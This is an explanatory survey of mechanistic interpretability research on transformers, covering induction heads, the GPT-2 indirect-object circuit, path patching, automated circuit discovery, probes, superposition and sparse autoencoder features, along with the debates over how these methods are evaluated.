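*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Catherine Olsson and others at Anthropic, followed 34 transformers through training to see whether induction heads matter more widely. Some had one to six layers, with or without MLP blocks, and others were full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Reading weights is much harder in models with MLP blocks, so the paper defined an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's logit.

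The paper hypothesized that induction heads produce most in-context learning, which it defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. It measured this as the difference in average prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token, where error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. The difference rose suddenly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the right token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50.

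Induction heads formed in the same window, when the training curve also has a bump. One-layer models, which cannot combine heads in this way, showed none of these changes. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models that changed became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

All this was only correlation, so the researchers also intervened. In one experiment they changed the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous position, which lets a single layer form induction heads. One-layer models then went through the sudden change too, and two-layer models went through it earlier. In another experiment they removed heads one at a time from small trained models. In those without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The paper graded its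 own evidence by model size:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

No ablations were run on the full-scale models, and each had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots, so a coincidence in timing is weaker evidence there. The paper describes a head in the largest model that passes the random-token test and also attends to the matching words when a sentence appears in English, French and German. Such examples make a broader role plausible. But larger models have room for many other combinations of heads, which might form at the same time and account for much of the in-context learning.

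### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for a complete circuit in an ordinary trained model. They chose GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, and tested it on prompts of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to a probability about 35 times as high.

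Ordinary activation patching changes everything that happens after the patched head, so it doesn't show whether the head affects the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. To test whether one head directly affects a later component, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", and record all activations.
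2. Run the original sentence again with the tested head's output taken from the three-name version. Hold every other head at its original output, so that the change cannot travel through them.
3. Record what the later component computes in this run.
4. Run the original sentence a last time, insert only that recorded value, and let everything after it respond normally.

The fall in the logit difference measures how much the direct path matters. The later component can be as specific as a single head's queries.

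Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that directly favoured "Mary". When they calculated what these heads would write if they attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then used another round of path patching to find heads that affect the queries of these three, and continued in this way back to the first layer. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven roles.

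| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
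| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are disabled |

Here, the induction heads help pass information to later heads about where the first "John" is, instead of predicting the next word as they usually do. Wang and colleagues did not work out how they do this.

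The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") pass on two kinds of information: which name appears twice, and where it first appeared. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. The resulting logit difference was close to

> 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

where P is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and T is the same for the name, or 0 if the name is random. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Position matters more than twice as much as the name. A list of heads would not have revealed this, because the same four heads carry both.

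### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also proposed three tests for a circuit, and many later studies adopted some form of them. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over three-name sentences. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, but removes information about which name. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model, C the circuit and K any set of heads in C.

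- **Faithfulness** requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the model's 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance.
- **Completeness** requires F(C without K) to stay close to F(M without K) for every K. If the model has a second mechanism that the circuit leaves out, removing the first from both will expose it.
- **Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to make a difference, at least once some other heads are gone.

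Every head passed the minimality test, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. In the completeness tests, the circuit and the model stayed close when the researchers removed random sets of heads, or all the heads in one role. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, showing that the model was using something the circuit lacked.

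"Interpretability in the Wild" also describes a simpler circuit, which leaves out the backup and negative heads and has fewer induction and duplicate-token heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, but the simpler circuit was easier to show to be incomplete. A close match to the model's logit difference is therefore poor evidence that a circuit includes everything that matters.

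All of these tests left the MLP blocks running normally. Removing any single block after the first did little damage, but removing all of them together changed the logit difference to −1.1, which means the wrong name got a higher logit than the right one. The circuit shows how information about the names moves between words, but the heads cannot do the task by themselves.

One prediction did come true. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

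### Automating the search

Finding the circuit took a long series of patching experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated this process with an algorithm called ACDC. It searches edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 small has about 32,900 edges if each head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs.

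ACDC starts at the output and moves backwards. It replaces the value on one edge with its value from a corrupted text, such as a three-name sentence, and measures how far the predictions move from those of the full model. It measures this with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. For example, if the threshold is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.20, ACDC removes an edge when doing so raises the divergence to 0.22, but keeps the next edge if removing it would raise the divergence from 0.22 to 0.35.

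ACDC's best result was on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the circuit that Michael Hanna and colleagues had found by hand, and recovered all five types of component in that circuit. On the indirect-object task, one run took eight minutes and found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found.

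However, the manual indirect-object circuit has 1,041 edges when written out in full, and ACDC missed parts of it. ACDC found the negative name movers only when the threshold was so low that it kept 443 edges, including some for heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented. It never found the negative name movers when it tracked the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, because removing a head that lowers the right answer's logit looks like an improvement.

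Conmy and colleagues also scored how well the edges matched the manual circuits, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is roughly chance. On the indirect-object task, ACDC scored 0.87 with the KL divergence and corrupted texts, 0.59 with the logit difference, and 0.54 when it replaced activations with zeros. Zeros worked better on a tiny transformer compiled from a program rather than trained, raising the score from 0.68 to 1.00. The manual circuits were an imperfect standard, since they probably included some unnecessary edges and left out some important ones.

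### Scores that depend on the ablation

The compiled transformer helped explain why the results varied so much. At each point in a text, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections supplies only the position of each character, which is the same in every text. Replacing that connection's value with its value from another text changes nothing, but replacing it with zero breaks the calculation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, noticed that Conmy and colleagues had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit while searching with a method that could not detect it. When Miller and colleagues matched the correct circuit to the search method, ACDC recovered it perfectly.

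Miller and colleagues then returned to the indirect-object circuit and its score of 87%. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular words, but had tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead matches that description more closely, and it gave a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues used activations from a single three-name sentence instead of an average, or when they ignored which word a head was acting on.

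A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores on their circuit. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, so a good average partly reflects errors that cancel out.

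Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They treat the ablation as part of the question being asked, and don't conclude that one method is right. Replacing activations with zeros removes even the information that a name comes next, so a circuit has to include the components that supply it to pass the test. If the replacements are instead averages over three-name sentences, that information is preserved and the circuit only has to choose the right name. This view is reasonable, but it means that "the circuit for indirect objects" doesn't refer to anything definite until someone specifies the ablation.

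### Why heads, and why these tasks

Heads are far fewer than neurons, so a researcher could patch every one in GPT-2 small and see the results in a single 12-by-12 grid. Once researchers had found an important head, they could also do calculations with its QK and OV matrices, and they could usually describe what the head did. Elhage and colleagues had found that neurons gave them less to calculate and were harder to describe.

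Software also helped, and what it could do affected what researchers tested. Anthropic had an internal tool called Garcon for reading activations from models of any size. Outside the company, Neel Nanda released TransformerLens in 2022. This free library loads open models and lets a researcher record or replace almost any activation with a few lines of code. Wang and colleagues shared their code in a version of its predecessor, Easy-Transformer. In early 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak proposed a set of connections for a circuit that completes Python documentation, but they tested only the heads because, according to Conmy and colleagues, they had no software for editing individual connections.

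The method worked best on a narrow kind of task. A logit difference requires one right token and one wrong one. Patching requires a second sentence that lines up with the first word for word, which is why Wang and colleagues used 15 templates and only names, places and objects that are a single token long. The same features kept their task popular. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it because it has a one-token answer, easy scoring, a controlled template and an existing literature to compare with. By then the circuit was so well known that GPT-5, in an answer reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), could describe its main roles and name individual heads, though it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic. An AI system that appears to discover this circuit may therefore be recalling it from training data.

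Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on language tasks in which the model predicts a person's name, a variable name, a two-digit number or a repeated token. When a model refuses a request or writes an argument over several paragraphs, there is usually no single right token to score and no matching sentence to patch from.

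## Features in the residual stream, 2016–2025

A model computes a vector at each layer for every token of any text, so researchers can read the whole vector at one layer without needing a single right token or a matching sentence. By 2016, they were training probes to predict properties such as a word's part of speech from this vector. Because a probe takes in the whole vector, they didn't have to decide in advance which neuron or head mattered.

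Probes turned out to be accurate on a wide range of tasks, which made it hard to tell what their accuracy meant. Suppose "keys" is a plural noun every time it appears in the training data. A probe that can recognise the word could memorise its label, even if the model has no general representation of plurals. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, one of 45, which stayed the same in every sentence. "Keys" might always count as a preposition. No language model could have learned these tags from text, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined

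> selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random version

The table gives percentages for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn almost any labelling of words. When the task was to find each word's grammatical parent, a probe of that kind did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on the real tags than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Accuracy may be higher in the first layer only because it is easier to tell from that layer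 which word the model is reading.

Control tasks are still in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the baseline for probes. They don't remove another limitation, described in course notes from the Bau Lab, a university research group. Each probe needs labels that someone chose beforehand, so it can't find a concept that nobody thought to look for.

### The logit lens

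In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, proposed a way to read the residual stream without labels or training. The logit lens takes the unembedding matrix U, which a model normally applies only to its final vector, and applies it to the vector x at an earlier layer:

> early prediction = softmax(U x)

Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so it is reasonable to try reading predictions from the stream before the last layer. In GPT-2, these early predictions often made sense, and they became more like the final prediction from layer to layer.

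*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, nothing readable appeared before layer 21. One reason is that a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers, whereas the unembedding matrix U fits only the last layer. The tuned lens therefore trains a small correction for each layer, which made the earlier layers readable too.

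Both lenses translate a vector into next-token predictions, but much of the information a model represents doesn't correspond to an obvious next token. For example, the vector at "table" might encode that the text is a legal contract, while a lens would show only which words are likely to follow.

### Three features in two dimensions

Someone who wants to list everything in a vector has to know how many things it can hold. A stream of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. But the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether they would use this extra room. Each network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h and then tries to rebuild the list:

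> h = Wx
>
> x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew the true features. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1.

With three equally important, rarely active features and two dimensions, the best solution is to point the directions 120 degrees apart. They are then A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction. The dot product of any two of these directions is cos 120° = −0.5, so an active feature subtracts half its value from the reading of each of the others. With b = 0, the results are:

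| Active features (value 1) | h | Readings of A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the interference is negative and ReLU removes it completely. When two are active, each appears at half strength, and when all three are active they cancel out. Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more are active in about 5% of the cases where any feature is active, compared with 57% if each is active half the time. A purely linear network can't filter out the interference, so it never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

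Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

> Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. In the triangle this is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and three features with two-thirds of a dimension each fill exactly two dimensions. The trained networks kept settling on a few such arrangements. Given five features of differing importance and two dimensions, they stored only the two most important when features were always active. They stored four, in two opposite pairs, when each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five, in a pentagon, at 90%. Networks tended to store features that never occurred together in opposite directions, and features that always occurred together at right angles.

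If large models also represent more features than they have neurons, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable. The toy networks show that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues thought some of the neat geometry was probably specific to those networks, and found it very unclear what carries over to real ones. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) built on the same toy model and found that more frequent features are better represented. In 2026, other researchers challenged the superposition hypothesis.

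Researchers also had no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues had in mind a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular, and nobody can check it for a given model.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It consists of an encoder, which calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder, which adds up the features' directions to rebuild the original vector x:

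> fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)
>
> x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and training sets eᵢ, dᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ. There are more features than dimensions, so many different combinations would rebuild x equally well. The training objective prefers combinations that use little:

> loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ |dᵢ|

The second term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. The term includes the length |dᵢ| because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty, without activating fewer features, by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long.

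Suppose a two-dimensional activation is (3, 4), b is zero and the dictionary contains three directions of length 1: "plural" (1, 0), "animal" (0, 1) and "several animals" (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.1, three possible decompositions compare like this:

| Decomposition | x̂ | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × plural + 4 × animal | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 × several animals | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
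| 4.95 × several animals | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. It also tends to make that feature's activation slightly too weak, an error known as shrinkage. The autoencoder would learn a single "several animals" feature even if the model had computed "plural" and "animal" separately and used them separately later. The training objective measures reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, and neither guarantees that the learned features match those the model uses.

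### From MLP activations to the residual stream

In 2023, two groups published results within weeks of each other from SAEs trained on different parts of the transformer. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) trained theirs on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Anthropic had already worked out how to analyse one-layer models without MLP blocks, so the MLP activations were the part left to explain. A one-layer model also took little compute to train, and its features act almost directly on the logits, which made their effects easy to calculate.

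Anthropic had earlier planned to build models with more interpretable neurons, as in its SoLU experiments. Bricken and colleagues abandoned this plan after finding that neurons can have several meanings even when superposition is impossible. In their example, a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, predicts the next token in four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on in one context, the model predicts that context's token with certainty but splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it turns on in two contexts, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

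They also deliberately chose a fairly weak algorithm, the SAE, whose encoder is about as simple as an MLP block. More powerful methods for finding sparse features exist, but they might recover information from the activations that the model itself cannot use.

"Towards Monosemanticity" focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose to 98% for strong activations and fell to 25% for the weakest. No neuron did anything similar, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a matching feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original feature.

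The researchers hand-picked such examples, so one of them, Adam Jermyn, also rated random features and neurons without knowing which was which. He saw examples from the whole range of activations, since many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single thing when only their strongest activations are shown. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning he couldn't guess what it represented, while the median feature scored 12. The gap is large, but it comes from one rater and 162 units, and the comparison left out 460 features that were never or hardly ever active.

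Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The residual stream has no neurons, and they found its coordinates no easier to interpret than random directions. Their training method was also "best suited to the residual stream". On MLP activations it produced many dead features, which never activate. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features might be active enough to describe.

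"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" scored features as OpenAI had scored neurons, by checking how well a written description predicts the activations. Its features scored much higher than those from older statistical methods in early layers, but this advantage shrank with depth and had nearly disappeared by the last layer. Individual scores varied even within an early layer, where a feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55 and one described as legal terms scored 0.19. On the indirect-object task, patching a few of these features changed the predictions as much as patching many components from a standard alternative. This was encouraging because the training had nothing to do with the task.

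*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Anthropic moved from MLP activations to the residual stream, and studied only one layer, halfway through the model. One reason was that the stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP block has neurons, so an SAE takes less compute to train and run. The researchers also suspected that a large model often spreads a feature across several layers, because training doesn't favor computing it in layer 17 over layer 18. An SAE on one MLP block would capture only part of such a feature. The residual stream contains the sum of the parts from all earlier layers, though later layers may still add more. The researchers chose a middle layer because they expected it to contain abstract concepts.

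The largest dictionary in "Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) had about 34 million features, of which roughly 65% were dead. Fewer than 300 were active on a typical token. To check whether the features merely reproduced individual neurons, the paper compared a sample of features from a smaller dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the sampled features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

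Some features responded to quite abstract properties. One responded to many kinds of programming error, in several languages, but not to a misspelling in ordinary English. When the researchers set it to a high value on correct code, the model produced a false error message. Another responded to functions that add numbers. Setting it to five times its maximum made the model give 3 as the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2.

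### The Golden Gate Bridge and public dictionaries

The best-known feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, even though Anthropic had trained the SAE only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its maximum value, the model wrote that it was the bridge. A few days later, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, which mentioned the bridge in answers about almost anything.

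Like the edited facts of 2022, the demonstration needed no explanation, and it probably did more than any measurement to make features famous. It shows that the direction influences what the model writes in the way its description predicts. But ten times the maximum is far outside the model's normal range, so the demonstration provides little evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strength. It also doesn't show that finding such a direction requires an SAE. *Scaling Monosemanticity* did compare some features with directions made by subtracting activations on a few negative examples from activations on positive ones. Those directions were uninterpretable and mostly failed to steer the model, though the researchers cautioned that the simpler method might work with more examples.

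Outsiders couldn't check any of this on Claude, whose weights are private. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the two smaller ones. Most university groups could not have trained so many SAEs themselves. Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin started, let anyone look up a feature, read an automatic description of it and the texts that activate it, and try steering a model with it. Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia made features easier for outsiders to study, as TransformerLens had done for attention heads. They also made the method much easier to criticise, since sceptics no longer had to train their own SAEs and defend the quality of the training.

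### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's features only approximate the original vector, and researchers can measure the gap by putting the approximation back into the model. When Bricken and colleagues did this, the model kept 79% of the benefit it normally gets from its MLP block. A dictionary of 131,072 features raised this to 94.5%. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its approximation, and the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This is a large loss, since perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the features explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

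Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error, but slowly. In 2024, OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When the dictionary's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

The SAEs were missing something systematic. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors in GPT-2 changed the model's predictions roughly two to four times as much as random errors of the same size. Joshua Engels and colleagues later showed that a linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activation. Some of the error may come from concepts that need several dimensions rather than one direction.

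Learned dictionaries also lack features for many rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. How often a concept appeared in the training data strongly predicted whether it had its own feature. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. They thought that finding all the features in every layer with the methods of the time would take far more computing power than training the model had.

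### Dictionaries that disagree

A larger dictionary can split a smaller one's features as well as add new ones. In Claude, one "San Francisco" feature became two in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven in the largest. In the one-layer model, one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three and then many more, and one dictionary had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suggested that small dictionaries summarise an ideal set of very fine features, in which case dictionary size hardly matters.

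In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues questioned whether SAE features are a model's basic units. They trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If the same method can divide features again, no level of division is obviously the basic one. Cunningham and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2023. As they varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, and no setting stood out as the right one.

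Even at a fixed size, the features an SAE finds depend on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values, and the SAEs shared 30% of their features. Some features are robust, since Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature reappeared in a different model. But they had chosen that feature because it was easy to study, and a script unlike anything else in the data is probably among the easiest features to find again.

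### Readable features in untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) gave SAEs a test much like Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. The random copies had learned nothing, so their features could not reflect learned concepts.

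For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 random features. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and used only the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. The scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions of the largest model. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were often similar too. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

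Random models can pass this test because language itself is sparse. Any particular word is rare, and a random network still turns the same word into similar vectors. An SAE can then find a feature for a word such as "nature", and a description of that feature will predict its activations very well. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights and found many such single-word features. But the remaining features made little sense to them, and automatic scores still differed between the shuffled and original models. Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap in small models.

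In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Because of this difference, Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing real, but their result undermines the average readability score, which many studies had used to show that their features were good. The evidence from steering is unaffected, because the readability of a random model's features has no bearing on whether a trained model uses its own.

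### Comparison with simpler methods

Readable features could still be worth having if they helped with practical tasks. In January 2025, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published AxBench, which compares ways of detecting a concept in text and of steering a model towards it. The concepts came from the descriptions of Gemma Scope features, a choice that should have favoured SAEs. Detection scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1. Steering scores run from 0 to 2 and are higher when the text mentions the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

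| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The simple difference, which had failed for Templeton and colleagues, was the best detector in Wu and colleagues' tests, where it had more labelled examples. Much of the SAEs' poor result came from choosing features by their descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the feature instead, the SAEs' detection score rose to 0.917. Steering did not improve similarly, and plain prompting worked far better for steering than either the simple difference or the SAE features.

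Two months later, the Google DeepMind team that included Neel Nanda also reported negative results, from trying to detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data. A linear probe on the whole residual stream was almost perfect. Probes on SAE features did worse, especially on unfamiliar requests, and training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes, which researchers had been using since 2016, had worked better than the SAEs meant to improve on them, and the team announced that it would give SAEs a lower priority.

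In defence of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued that AxBench had steered with the wrong features. A feature that is active when a concept appears may have little effect on the output, while a different feature causes the model to write about that concept. Choosing features by their effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold, which made SAEs competitive with methods trained on labelled examples.

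The other reply, from Kenny Peng and colleagues, was that SAEs are for discovering concepts nobody has thought of, whereas the negative results came from tasks where the concept was known. Templeton and colleagues had made a similar argument, using the example of a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for a representation of black and white pieces, and the evidence suggested that the model didn't store the board as directions. Nanda and others then found directions that distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The earlier probes had used the wrong labels, a mistake that can't occur with a method that doesn't use labels.

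This second reply is the more convincing, and Google DeepMind's results don't contradict it. But accepting it means giving up a larger hope from 2023, that features might be the parts a model computes with. Even then, Bricken and colleagues left open whether features were only "a convenient post-hoc description". A tool for generating hypotheses only has to suggest things worth testing by other means, and these don't have to be the model's true parts.

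### The computation behind a snapshot

Even a perfect dictionary for one layer would describe the residual stream at only one point in the computation. Its features describe what the stream contains without showing which components put it there. Suppose a "plural subject" feature is active at "table" in "The keys on the table". An attention head may have copied that information from "keys", or an MLP neuron may have computed it from other information in the stream. The dictionary gives the same features in both cases if the resulting vector is the same.

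Ablation shows whether a feature affects later computation, but not how. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", whose answer is Sacramento. The five features whose removal most impaired the model's answer represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These look like the steps of an inference, although the researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked. All five came from the same layer, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model inferred California from the Lakers or reached both directly from the player's name.

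Cunningham and colleagues tried to partly trace how features were computed by ablating features in one layer and measuring the effect on a feature in the next. They traced a feature that predicts a closing bracket back to earlier features for the kinds of text that come before one. The ablations show how strongly each earlier feature affects the later one on the texts they tested. They don't explain how the attention heads and MLP neurons in between turn one set of features into the next. An SAE can't learn this either, because it is trained only to reconstruct its input vector. A transcoder learns to produce an MLP block's output from its input, so it is a sparse model of the block's computation.

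## Circuits built from features, 2024–2025

Tracing how one SAE feature produces another through an MLP block is difficult because each feature is usually a combination of many neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that the effect of one feature on the next passes through all of those neurons, each of which applies its own nonlinear function. Researchers could follow every neuron, which makes the circuit enormous, or estimate the overall effect, which may differ from text to text.

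### Sparse feature circuits and transcoders

In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues chose to estimate. The nodes of their sparse feature circuits are SAE features at particular points in the model. An edge is an estimate of how much one feature affects the output by way of another:

> edge = change in feature 1 × slope of feature 2 with respect to feature 1 × slope of m with respect to feature 2

As before, m is the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". Suppose that changing "keys" to "key" lowers a "plural subject" feature by 2. If each unit of that feature raises a "plural verb" feature by 0.5, and each unit of the "plural verb" feature raises m by 0.1, then the change lowers m by 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 through the edge between the two features.

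Marks and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement, among other behaviours, in this way. Because SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, the circuits also contain error nodes. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* explains that an error node is the difference between the model's real activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it. An error node can affect the output like any other node, but nobody can say what it represents.

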